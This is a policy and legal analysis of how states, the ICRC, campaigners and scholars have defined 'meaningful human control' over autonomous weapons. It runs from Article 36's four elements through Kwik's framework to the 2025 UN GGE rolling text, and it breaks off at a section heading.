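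In 2019 the Netherlands was still telling the GGE that the existing legal framework sufficed, but the Dutch government later changed its mind. In December 2021 the same two advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (2021) and its legal counterpart, recommended a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of semi-autonomous ones. In its response, the Dutch government (2022) wrote that the country had long been among the states that wanted the law clarified but would not accept a ban or new obligations.

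The Netherlands used Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" for years while rejecting the law that Article 36 wanted. By 2023 it supported a legally binding document, but its *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva* (2023) calls for an explicit reference to "human judgement and control", without the word "meaningful".

### Judgement or control?

The United States avoided the phrase "meaningful human control" from the start. Its Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, before Article 36 published its first list. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department kept that wording when it revised the directive in 2023. In August 2018 the US delegation defended the choice at the CCW in a working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development,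 Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*.

"Appropriate" was meant to avoid a fixed level. The delegation argued that the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons, settings and even the functions of one weapon. Defences such as Phalanx and Patriot hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be better for them. Article 36 had disliked the word because it set no fixed level.

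The delegation also argued for "judgment" over "control". It pointed out that an operator may control every part of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, pressing a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. People can also lose control and still get what they intend. For example, the US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The delegation concluded that machines should carry out human intentions, and that the term "human control" obscures this aim.

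Article 36 had used almost the same button-pressing example in 2016 to show that such an operator lacks meaningful control. The two sides therefore agreed that something was missing in this case but disagreed about what to call it. Article 36 had answered the general point in November 2017, accepting the need for judgement and describing control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into the workings of a technology. On this view, studying control means asking how judgement is transmitted through the interface, the commander's grasp of the setting, and the way people develop and manage the weapon. The Dutch advisers had already argued that meaningful human control always includes judgement, but that judgement does not always include control.

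Article 36's answer seems stronger. A commander's judgment, however good, makes no difference to the attack unless the commander can limit the weapon, redirect it or decide not to launch it. The aircraft example is also less helpful than it looks. Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, so engineers can permanently build in the intention to avoid it, but whether a commander should want to strike a particular vehicle depends on what is around it at the time.

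Much of the dispute was about law more than wording. The American delegation opposed setting new international standards because technology might soon make them obsolete, and it proposed that states share their practices and review their own weapons. It also described the directive as a "deliberate decision" to permit weapons programmed to make targeting decisions. Article 36 did not reject all such weapons, but it wanted a person to make a new judgement for each attack. The phrase "judgment over the use of force" does not require this, so a state could satisfy it with one careful decision covering a long mission.

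Yet the directive has more of Article 36's conditions in it than most statements by governments that welcomed the phrase:

| Element | What the directive requires, according to the US delegation |
|---|---|
| Technology | Realistic tests, including against a reacting enemy; a search for unexpected behaviour; interfaces that trained operators can readily understand |
| Information | Training in what the system can and cannot do; feedback on its status |
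| Judgement and intervention | Engagements that finish within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask for human input; clear procedures for switching functions off |
| Accountability | Senior officials review new uses of autonomy before development and again before fielding; other officials certify operators' training |

The directive matches Article 36's elements least well on accountability, because reviews and certificates assign responsibility beforehand without settling who answers for an unlawful strike. On intervention it is firmer than Article 36, which wrote only that a capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for longer operations. The reasoning is also similar. The delegation explained that a strike on an authorised target can count as "unintended" if circumstances have changed since the authorisation, for instance because the parties have negotiated a ceasefire. The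 directive came first, however, so it did not take these points from Article 36. Its standard, "consistent with commander and operator intentions", gives a reviewer something to look for but sets no limit in minutes or hours.

### "Sufficient" and "necessary"

Other governments kept the word "control" but replaced "meaningful", usually with less explanation. In 2016 South Africa supported "necessary human control", while Canada mentioned meaningful human control and appropriate human judgement as alternatives. France and Germany wrote in a joint working paper of November 2017 that humans should continue to exert "sufficient control". By then Article 36, which collected these quotations, called "meaningful" a placeholder and accepted that other words would do.

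Article 36's more serious complaint was that the Franco-German paper reserved the label LAWS for "fully autonomous" weapons but then suggested that these could still be under sufficient human control. If so, "fully autonomous" covers some weapons that a reader might expect it to exclude.

Germany told the 2014 meeting that meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions was important. Its move to a joint text with France probably owed more to alliance politics than to any theory of control. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes in *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »* a government that wanted to be a good partner to France, which would not support a full ban, and that looked for a position to please everyone. Five years after the 2014 meeting, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, were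 still urging the German government to begin by defining "human control", perhaps in a defence ministry strategy paper.

Human Rights Watch (2018) told the GGE in its *Statement on Meaningful Human Control* that virtually all states wanted to keep human control over the use of force, whatever words they used for it, and that this was a basis for negotiating a treaty. The statement described the vocabulary fairly, but governments could agree that people must be substantially involved and still disagree about whether that means judging each attack or approving a targeting plan.

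### British parameters

The British government had promised human control since 2013 without explaining what it consisted of. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (April 2016) added that the UK seemed to be the only state that had explicitly ruled out new international law. In 2022 the government published a new policy rejecting systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a reaction from British members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the government's decision to drop an earlier definition that covered only machines able to understand higher-level command intent. But the campaigners thought the new phrase could mean almost anything, and they complained that the policy did not mention how long a weapon runs, how far it ranges or what its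 target profiles are.

Members of the House of Lords then asked what the phrase meant, and UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons* collects the replies. The Bishop of Oxford asked for an assurance that a human would supervise any decision to take a life at the moment it was made, but ministers did not give one. The government had warned in its policy that human supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance", and it now said that people could also exercise control by setting a system's operational parameters. Alistair Burt had given the Commons nearly the same answer in 2013.

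The campaigners accepted that limits on time, area and types of target are a form of control, and objected that the government would not say what the limits were. Article 36's own list does not set them either, but it does name the things a state must limit. The government's replies also restored the word "meaningful", describing the British goal as "meaningful and context-appropriate" human control, without including the conditions that Article 36 meant the word to stand for.

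### What the Guiding Principles kept

The GGE's main agreed text of the period is a list of eleven Guiding Principles from 2019, which extended a 2018 list. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, observes that in the 2018 version states agreed only to retain human responsibility for decisions on lethal force. The 2019 version went slightly further.

The principles cover accountability more fully than Article 36's other elements. Principle (b) requires states to keep humans responsible for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Principle (d) requires them to operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control, the only phrase in which the word "control" appears. Principle (c) refers instead to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a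 weapon's life. Its quality and extent depend on the context and the weapon. This wording could fit both the American term "appropriate" and the Dutch idea of a wider loop. The principles also call for weapon reviews and for risk assessment during design and testing, which touches on the technology element. No principle covers what a commander must know before an attack or when someone must be able to stop one.

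States that wanted more had already split over the form it should take. In August 2018, according to the Dutch peace organisation PAX (2019), Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a treaty guaranteeing meaningful human control, while France and Germany proposed a political declaration.

In a working paper for the GGE, France (2021) partly defined "sufficient". Building on principles (b), (c) and (d), it asked that humans always set the rules of use and engagement, fix a precise framework for the mission and make the critical decisions on the use of force. Proposals before the GGE that year described such a framework as covering the objective, the types of target and limits in time and space. Article 36 had raised roughly the same matters in its 2013 memo, but the resemblance alone does not show that the drafters took them from the memo.

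Austria kept the phrase "meaningful human control" and attached conditions to it. Its *Revised working paper* requires states to recheck an autonomous weapon against a list of conditions whenever its functioning changes, including when machine learning or the underlying data causes the change. Article 36 had suggested in 2017 that new software might call for a fresh review. Austria turned that suggestion into a continuous duty, from research to use, under an international framework. By 2024 Austria was calling for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control.

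In May 2023 the GGE agreed on a report that came closer to the conditions than any earlier consensus text. It stated that, when necessary, states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. The report did not use the phrase "meaningful human control". It recommended the limits without requiring them and gave no figures. The words "when necessary" left each state to decide when the limits applied, and the GGE carried that question into its later rolling text.

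## How did the Red Cross, campaigners and scholars rewrite the list?

While governments argued over which adjective to put before "human control", a UN institute, a Washington think tank, the ICRC, a coalition of campaigners and a growing number of academics wrote their own lists of what that control should involve. Some of these lists came before Article 36 set out its four elements in 2016, and others came after.

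Many of these authors knew one another. Richard Moyes of Article 36, the legal researcher Maya Brehm and Neil Davison all took part in a meeting on the concept that UNIDIR held in May 2014. Brehm thanked Moyes and Davison for comments on a draft of her 2017 study, and by 2019 she was writing for Article 36. Davison co-wrote a 2020 report on human control for the ICRC and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. When two lists look alike, one author may have read the other's draft, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

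### The lists of 2014 and 2015

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control set out the strictest list in May 2014. The committee wanted a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and to be able to react to any change since planning. Someone had to take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to think about the target and the likely accidental effects, and there had to be a way to stop the attack quickly.

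That year UNIDIR discussed eight matters that shape control, without setting conditions: how well users understand the weapon, limits on area, limits on time, predictability, whether the targets are objects or people, whether the weapon moves, how fully it must comply with the law, and verification. It had practical doubts about several of them. A weapon with a time limit might switch itself on again when the time ran out, and it is hard to check that a weapon out of radio range has stopped searching for targets. Armies have also often used weapons in settings their designers never intended, which weakens any promise to keep a weapon at sea. Verification, meaning how outsiders could check that a state was following a rule, has no counterpart among Article 36's four elements.

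A year later, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) quoted Article 36's 2013 list and the robot arms committee's conditions, but dismissed the committee's conditions as idealised. The Dutch advisers took their remark about the catapult from this primer. Horowitz and Scharre then looked at how people control weapons now, including a squad entering a building, a fighter pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, a bombing raid on a target that others have chosen, and a ship's automatic missile defences. In every case, they argued, people make informed decisions and know enough to judge whether the action is lawful.

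Horowitz and Scharre's primer changed Article 36's 2013 list in several ways. They kept its standard of "adequate" information, because "full" awareness rarely exists in war. They replaced the operator's "positive action" with an informed, conscious decision, which one person may make and another carry out. They added the design and testing of the weapon and the training of its users. They removed accountability because, in their view, a person who decides knowingly is already answerable for the decision. Article 36 added technology to its own list a year later, though the dates alone don't show that it was following the primer.

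A standard based on what all accepted weapons have in common cannot rule out any of them. Horowitz and Scharre wanted this result because they thought states would never adopt a definition that outlawed uncontroversial weapons. This makes diplomatic sense, but the absence of controversy doesn't prove that users are in control. They wrote that automatic defences, which at least 30 countries own, had raised no significant questions in decades of use. Yet they noted in a footnote that American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing the pilots.

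### Two lists from the ICRC

The ICRC, the Geneva-based organisation that promotes and helps to develop IHL, published its views on 11 April 2016, the opening day of the CCW meeting for which Article 36 wrote its key elements. The ICRC (2016) named five considerations for establishing what human control requires:

- the predictability of the weapon in its expected circumstances of use;
- its reliability in those circumstances;
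- human intervention during development, deployment and use;
- "knowledge and accurate information" about the weapon and the context of its use;
- accountability afterwards.

The ICRC wrote that others had suggested these considerations but did not say who. Moyes is a likely source for some of them. He had contributed a paper to an ICRC expert meeting the month before, and the ICRC was writing in light of that meeting. Article 36's list also has "accurate information" and "context of use". Given the shared wording, the ICRC probably took the information element from Article 36. Accountability was such a common theme by then that its presence in both lists is little evidence of borrowing.

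The ICRC left out transparency and human judgement, both of which Article 36 had included. It also extended intervention to cover the weapon's whole life, so a programmer's work years before a war could count. But the ICRC doubted that this was enough. It divided control into three stages: development, the decision to activate the weapon, and the period when the weapon finds and strikes targets. People clearly exercise control in the first two, but the ICRC left open whether that could make up for little or no control in the third. It also left open whether a person must judge each individual attack, though Article 36 had already said that a person must.

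Predictability mattered most to the ICRC. It thought users' ability to foresee a weapon's effects depends on factors such as its task, targets, surroundings, movement, running time and ability to adapt. A fixed missile defence with one task in an uncluttered area may be predictable enough, but a mobile weapon that adapts its behaviour and searches for several kinds of target among civilians may not be. The ICRC described human intervention as a way to reduce the remaining risk, and so ranked the elements, which Article 36 never did.

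The ICRC also had a second list. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, quotes an ICRC statement from the same month that calls for "strict operational constraints" on the task, the targets, the environment, and the area and time of operation, as well as human oversight and the ability to switch the weapon off. A government can write such constraints into a rule more easily than "knowledge", and the ICRC built its policy on them over the next five years.

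### A floor instead of a definition

In 2016 Crootof, an American law professor, compared four lists: the robot arms committee's, Horowitz and Scharre's, Article 36's and the ICRC's. She thought such lists improved the debate but did not make the principle precise. Under Horowitz and Scharre's version, for example, states would argue about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful".

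She saw advantages in this. States often agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life. A loose standard can also adapt to weapons nobody has built yet. She proposed only a minimum, or "floor", which would rule out interpretations of meaningful human control that conflict with or weaken distinction, proportionality and precautions. Her concern applies to cyber defence, where attacks can be too fast for people to handle and a rule requiring timely human approval of every countermeasure could leave a network undefended.

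The floor is a sensible safeguard against using "control" to excuse an unlawful attack, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether control was present. The hope that states would settle the content later has so far not been met, after twelve years of discussion in the CCW.

In *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy, Brehm (2017) set a stricter standard than Article 36 had. She cited Article 36 but based her argument on the law, and concluded that people must exercise "active and constant" control over every attack, meaning continuous or at least frequent, periodic control. She also concluded that they must limit each attack in space and time so that they can notice changes and adjust.

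Brehm also pointed out that much armed force is used outside battle. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can reportedly detect a person three kilometres away in daylight. Its buyers have placed it on the border with North Korea, at air bases in the United Arab Emirates and at a palace in Abu Dhabi. An operator currently has to unlock it before it can fire. Outside hostilities, human rights law generally requires guards to justify force against each person individually, which leaves very little room for shooting people because they match a target profile. Brehm therefore wanted someone personally involved in every such use of force. Article 36's legal argument relies on the rules for attacks in war, so it doesn't cover guarding a palace in peacetime.

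### From conditions to bans

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic had asked for a ban in April 2016 without listing conditions. In their memorandum, they relied on Article 36's description of what control covers and, like Article 36, wanted control over individual attacks. They added the precedent of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote command. States had therefore already banned a weapon partly because no person chose when it went off or whom it harmed.

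The precedent shows that such a ban is possible, but mines are an easier case. A mine that its victim triggers is physically different from one that a soldier triggers, while no comparable difference separates a munition that searches for ten minutes from one that searches for ten hours.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots tried to write the missing rules in November 2019, when it published the elements of a treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch explained them three months later. Docherty, in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), sorts the components of control into three groups:

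- *decision-making*: operators understand the surroundings and the weapon, and have time to deliberate;
- *technological*: the weapon is predictable and reliable, passes information to its operator and allows someone to intervene;
- *operational*: limits on where and when the weapon operates and what it can target.

Docherty attributed these groups to international discussions and expert publications in general. She quoted Article 36 only to defend the word "meaningful", but she also used "target profiles", which Article 36 had used as the title of a paper the previous August. Article 36 was a founding member of the Campaign, so she clearly adopted at least some of its vocabulary.

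The Campaign's version strengthened the limits on area, time and targets the most. Article 36 had placed them under information, but now a treaty can set them directly. Accountability is no longer a component but a reason for requiring control. The ability to intervene has become a feature of the machine, and the text doesn't require anyone to be watching and ready to use it.

The Campaign then proposed two bans. One covers weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, such as those whose machine learning is too complex for users to understand. The other covers weapons that target people, even under meaningful human control, on the grounds that killing a person based on weight, heat or sound data violates human dignity. By proposing the second ban, the Campaign in effect conceded that control is not sufficient. Article 36 was moving the same way, and published a paper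 by Brehm on the targeting of people in the same month. Docherty expected missile defences such as Iron Dome to remain lawful, since they operate within tight limits, aim at munitions and allow a human override.

The ICRC was approaching the same result in a more practical way. In June 2020, Boulanin, Davison and two colleagues published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* for SIPRI and the ICRC. They divided control measures into limits on how the weapon operates (its targets, area and running time), control of the environment, such as keeping civilians out, and arrangements for people to supervise the weapon and intervene. Designers and commanders can carry out all of these measures, whereas Article 36's elements are partly about what people know. A reviewer can check whether a map marks an exclusion zone much more easily than whether a commander understood the map.

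In May 2021 the ICRC turned this work into a call for new binding rules. It asked states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against people. For the rest it wanted four kinds of restriction:

- on targets, for example by allowing only objects that are military by nature;
- on duration, area and scale, so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
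- on situations, for example by keeping the weapons away from civilians;
- on how people and machines work together, so that someone can supervise, intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, called the ICRC's position ground-breaking. It required control over the specific attack, as Article 36 had argued, which settled a question the ICRC had left open in 2016. The restriction on targets also avoids one of the judgements that would be hardest for a machine. A person has to keep reassessing whether a bridge is a military objective, but a tank is military by nature and remains so. A weapon that may strike only tanks still has to tell a tank from a tractor, and a person still has to weigh the harm to anyone nearby.

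The ICRC's position comes closer to a standard that reviewers could apply than anything it wrote in 2016. A reviewer can see whether a target profile includes people. But the ICRC gave no figures for duration, area or scale, and its ban on unpredictable weapons depends on the word "sufficiently", which brings back Article 36's sufficiency test. The position's similarity to the Campaign's two bans does not show which organisation followed the other.

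Scholars who supported a treaty also used Article 36's work. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) cited the key elements and argued that states should make meaningful human control a binding obligation. In October 2023 the ICRC's president joined the UN Secretary-General in asking states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The ICRC still uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but its policy now consists of bans and limits.

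### Kwik's attempt to join the lists

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, made the most thorough attempt to combine all these lists into one that a commander could use. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) blamed the concept's vagueness on the habit of proposing criteria without connecting them to one another or to the way armed forces plan attacks. Kwik found that Article 36's elements and the ICRC's five considerations agreed well but were hard to merge. For instance, only one of the two includes transparency, and dozens of other lists exist.

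Kwik collected statements from 2013 to 2021 by states, NGOs, international organisations and scholars about what contributes to meaningful human control, and gave them all equal weight. The starting point was a set of six categories from a 2020 Swedish study by Amanda Musco Eklund. Kwik reworked these into five "facets" and then searched the same texts for causal phrases such as "is a function of" or "can be achieved by", to see which facets depended on which. The result is a sequence for the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon:

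- *Awareness.* The deployer learns how the weapon works and fails, what is in the area, and how the weapon will react to it, including to enemy countermeasures.
- *Weaponeering.* The deployer decides whether this weapon suits this target, and rejects it if it does not.
- *Context control.* The deployer limits targets, tasks, area and time, or closes the area to civilians. A live link through which an operator supervises the weapon and can intervene also belongs here.
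- *Predictability.* This is a result of awareness and context control.
- *Accountability.* This is a result of everything before it.

After the attack, the deployer assesses what happened and uses the findings in the next decision.

The most useful change is that predictability and accountability become goals instead of actions. A commander cannot simply supply predictability, but she can work toward it by studying the weapon and shrinking the area in which it operates. The change also means that predictability no longer appears twice, as it does in Article 36's list.

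The sequence also helps clarify whether strength in one element can make up for weakness in another, which Article 36 left unclear. Kwik cites the military lawyer Mark Roorda's observation that a commander who finds a weapon hard to understand will restrict its use more tightly. Weak awareness can therefore lead to stricter context control. But Kwik also refers to an earlier article in which he and Tom van Engers argued that no lawful use is possible if a weapon's AI is too opaque for the deployer to understand. The two positions are compatible only if tighter limits stop helping beyond some point, and Kwik does not say where that point lies. In the published peer reviews of Kwik's article, a reviewer made a related criticism, suggesting that Kwik had possibly underestimated the "black box" problem.

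Under Kwik's sequence, the deployer of the munition that circles for six hours looking for one model of tank, and that nobody can call back, would find out what else the sensor might mistake for that tank, get fresh intelligence about the area, consider another weapon, and set the smallest workable area and time. This is much more practical than a list of four nouns, but it does not settle whether the deployer must be able to recall the munition. The live link was the only facet on which Kwik found open disagreement. Some authors rejected it as a legal requirement, others insisted on it, and Kwik cites one author on both sides. Article 36 had left the question open in 2017. Kwik kept the link in the framework with a warning that opinions differ.

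So the synthesis works best where nobody had objected. The second peer reviewer complained that the synthesis was the paper's only novelty. That undervalues the causal links, which few earlier lists had, but the method does have a weakness. Kwik looked for what many sources have in common, and many of them had borrowed from one another. Article 36 alone supplied several of them. Their agreement shows that an idea spread, but it is weaker evidence that commanders need it.

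A common worry about accountability is that the programmer understands the weapon but is far from the attack, while the commander is close to the attack but can plead ignorance. Kwik argues that under his sequence the same person understands the weapon and decides to use it, so they can't plead ignorance, and accountability "follows naturally". Horowitz and Scharre had reasoned similarly. This explains why a court could fairly blame the deployer, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will investigate.

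Kwik's framework sets out what to observe and in what order, but it gives no threshold for meaningful human control, and Kwik did not claim to have produced a test. The article ends by leaving it to later legal work to settle how much transparency designers must build in and how much intelligence a commander must gather.

### Lists since 2022

Later authors have not said how much control is enough either. Boutin and Woodcock (2024), in *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, still called the notion relatively indeterminate and difficult to put into operation. Their list covers understanding of the system and its surroundings, ways to monitor its reliability and check that it is usable, explicit rules of use and engagement, precisely defined missions, and room for legal judgement. It is close to what France proposed to the GGE in 2021. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), on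 army command and control, reproduces the list and concludes that standard army procedures already give commanders "acceptable, albeit not absolute" control. That conclusion is hard to dispute or confirm because the list doesn't define "acceptable".

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) goes furthest towards quantifying human control. It scores control on five weighted dimensions: 0.25 each for how well the state understands the system and can predict it, 0.30 for the ability to override it, and 0.10 each for the time available to intervene and for auditing afterwards. The paper calls the weights illustrative and reports finding no published weighting to use instead. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and the score is a plain weighted sum, a system with full marks on everything except time to intervene would score 0.9, even if nobody ever had time to use the override.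 Simply adding up the elements is therefore misleading, because an override and the time to use it are each worth little without the other.

Scholars still disagree about the basic concepts. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes meaningful human control as a set of "implementable core elements" and, later, as more of a philosophy than an actionable theory. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes a different term and notes that there is still no agreed benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

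### Why these elements and no others?

Some critics have objected to listing elements of control at all. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained in 2018 that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of meaningful human control, and so could not tell which rules to derive from the concept. Without a theory, nobody can say whether a list is complete or what to do when two items conflict.

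They offered a theory with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in its design or use to properly understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon while it operates, and Kwik counts the two philosophers among those who reject a live link as a strict requirement.

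Amoroso and Tamburrini started from ethics and law and reached a stricter result. They credited Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate, and identified three roles for the human. A person must act as a fail-safe when the weapon is about to hit the wrong target, be accountable for the outcome, and make the moral decision to use force, out of respect for the dignity of those it affects. They argued that different weapons may need different amounts of control to preserve these roles, but that the default should be a high level because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could make exceptions for specific weapons and uses by agreement, but not unilaterally.

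The charge that the items are arbitrary fails, because Article 36 argued that the law requires a person to judge each attack, and most of its elements follow from that. That person needs accurate information, a weapon that behaves as the information suggests, and time to decide, and may need a way to stop the attack if circumstances change. But the theories still matter, because they can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. Article 36's list does not settle whether the tank-hunting munition is acceptable, for example. The munition could pass under tracking and tracing if its designers had anticipated the circumstances well, but it would fail under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default unless states had agreed to an exception.

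### One commander or a whole organisation?

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied military targeting, objected in 2019 that the debate concentrates on the person next to the weapon. Armed forces spread control over a long process. In Horowitz and Scharre's example of a pre-planned air strike, commanders, lawyers and others choose and approve the target. The pilot flies there, and sensors and computers find the target and guide the bomb. The pilot may know little about why the target was chosen. If every participant had to satisfy every element, much of ordinary air warfare would not meet the standard.

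Article 36's list doesn't require one person to do all the work. Its 2013 version covered "others responsible for attack planning" as well as the operator, and article 57 of Additional Protocol I binds "those who plan or decide", in the plural. The risk is that everyone does their part correctly but nobody judges the attack as a whole. An engineer may write a sound profile of an engine's heat, an intelligence officer may correctly report farms in the area, and a planner may draw a reasonable search box, without anyone checking whether the farms' tractors also match the profile.

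Kwik's deployer is the best answer so far, because one identifiable person has to put the information together before the launch. But it is incomplete. Kwik concedes that the deployer depends on earlier decisions about design, purchase and strategy, and an officer can't ask for a feature that the ministry declined to buy. Crootof also noted that there was no agreement on whether control belongs with the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders the attack or the soldier who carries it out.

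### Does the list confuse design with use?

Article 36's first element describes a machine, while the other three mostly concern what people know and do during or after a particular attack. A commander can't make a weapon reliable, and no factory test can show whether a future operator will step in on time. The ICRC separated the stages of a weapon's life in the same month that Article 36 published its list. The Campaign put technology and operations in separate categories, and Kwik left design out almost entirely. By contrast, the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* returns to Article 36's 2013 list and argues that experts should trace the human judgement embedded in a weapon through its whole life cycle.

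Design and use should be kept together because a weapon that is reliable in a desert may be erratic in a town. Engineers can therefore certify it only for certain conditions, which commanders have to respect. Design rules alone would make a well-made weapon acceptable anywhere, while commanders governed only by rules on use would have to compensate for bad engineering. The real omission in Article 36's list is who must show what, and when. The organisation's 2017 questions for weapon reviewers filled part of that gap, for the period before a weapon enters service.

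The table shows how far each list covers Article 36's four areas, and what evidence connects it to Article 36.

| List | Technology | Information | Judgement and intervention | Accountability | Link to Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR, 2014 | Predictability | Understanding of the weapon and its surroundings | Limits on time and area; no duty to intervene | Partly, under verification | Credits it with the phrase; Moyes joined its meeting |
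| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Design, testing and training | Enough to judge lawfulness | Conscious decision; no recall | A result of the other items | Quote its 2013 list |
| ICRC, 2016 | Predictability and reliability, without transparency | Weapon and context | Intervention at any stage; no mention of judgement | Included | Shared wording; source unnamed |
| Brehm, 2017 | People can explain algorithmic decisions | Enough to notice changes | Constant or frequent control of each attack | Not a separate item | Cites it; Moyes commented on a draft |
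| Campaign (Docherty), 2019–2020 | Predictability, reliability and information for the operator | Weapon and surroundings | Time to deliberate; a means to intervene | A reason for control | Quotes it; Article 36 is a member |
| ICRC, 2021 | Ban on unpredictable weapons | Users must understand the effects | Supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | Not a separate item | Parallel |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021 | Not a separate role | Not a separate role | Fail-safe and moral decision-maker | Someone who can answer for the outcome | Credit it with making control central |
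| Kwik, 2022 | Understanding of the weapon; predictability as a goal | Awareness of weapon, area and their interaction | Decision to deploy; live link disputed | A goal | Cites four of its papers |
| Boutin and Woodcock, 2024 | Reliability and usability | System and surroundings | Legal judgement; no recall | Not a separate item | Parallel |

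## How much of the list is in the UN text of 2025 and 2026?

Campaigners' and scholars' lists do not bind any government, but the GGE's rolling text could have become the basis for binding rules. In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the text from session to session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported using it as the basis for negotiations.

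The table compares the four elements with the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*. States had agreed to this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

| Article 36's element | Nearest clauses in the December text | Verb | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Part III, 2: no use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects; Part IV, 4A: testing and realistic simulations; Part V, 3A: understandable interfaces | "Prohibited" for the first, "should" for the others | The words "predictable", "reliable" and "transparent" |
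| Information | Part IV, 4: commanders and operators understand the weapon's capabilities and limits; Part V, 3C: training | "Should" | Knowledge of the actual surroundings; any amount |
| Judgement and intervention | Part III, 6: "context-appropriate human judgement and control"; Part III, 7A–E: five measures to ensure it | "Is needed" for the principle, "should" for the measures | A new judgement for each attack; a person who must be able to step in |
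| Accountability | Part V, 1, 2, 4 and 5: responsibility stays with people; states investigate incidents and suppress violations | Mostly "must" | A standard for who answers for what |

### Five measures that states "should" take

The central clause of Part III makes context-appropriate human judgement and control necessary for complying with international law. The text only recommends the five measures that give this phrase its content, and the words "inter alia" mark them as examples. A government could therefore ignore all five and still claim to exercise context-appropriate control in another way. The drafters used mandatory verbs mostly where they thought the law already imposed a duty, as in the ban on weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL.

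Measure A of the rolling text calls for a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give "due regard" to ethics. Under measure B, those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The ICRC proposed similar limits in 2021, but the rolling text omits the ICRC's purpose for them, which was to let people exercise judgement and control over a *specific attack*.

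The omission matters because most of Article 36's legal argument depended on the phrase "over individual attacks". Suppose a commander sends out a weapon for two days, over one district, with permission for twelve engagements. Measure B is met once someone has set those limits so that the effects stay foreseeable. Article 36 would also ask whether the twelve engagements belong to one attack or several, since it wanted a new human judgement before each attack. The December text has no such rule. However, a reviewer can count engagements much more easily than attacks, whose boundaries the law leaves vague.

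Measure C comes closest to Article 36's position that a machine may not set its own military objective. Under it, the system should not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly", including through machine learning while it operates, without human intervention.

Under Measure D, which covers intervention, States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, so either is enough. A munition that circles for six hours looking for a tank and then blows itself up would meet this measure, even if its crew cannot call it back after learning, ten minutes in, that the tank's unit has surrendered. Self-destruction limits how long a mistake can last but does not let anyone correct it. Roff and Moyes had allowed "another system, process, or human" to intervene, so on this point the UN text is nearer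 to their version than to Article 36's paper.

Measure E, the strictest of the five, would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects", which, read literally, excludes people as targets. It too is worded only as something states "should" do.

Under Part I, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a human has set the target parameters. Alistair Burt had called setting those parameters "the human element". Under measure B, however, it remains one of the main ways of controlling the weapon.

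### Knowledge of the weapon, but not of the place

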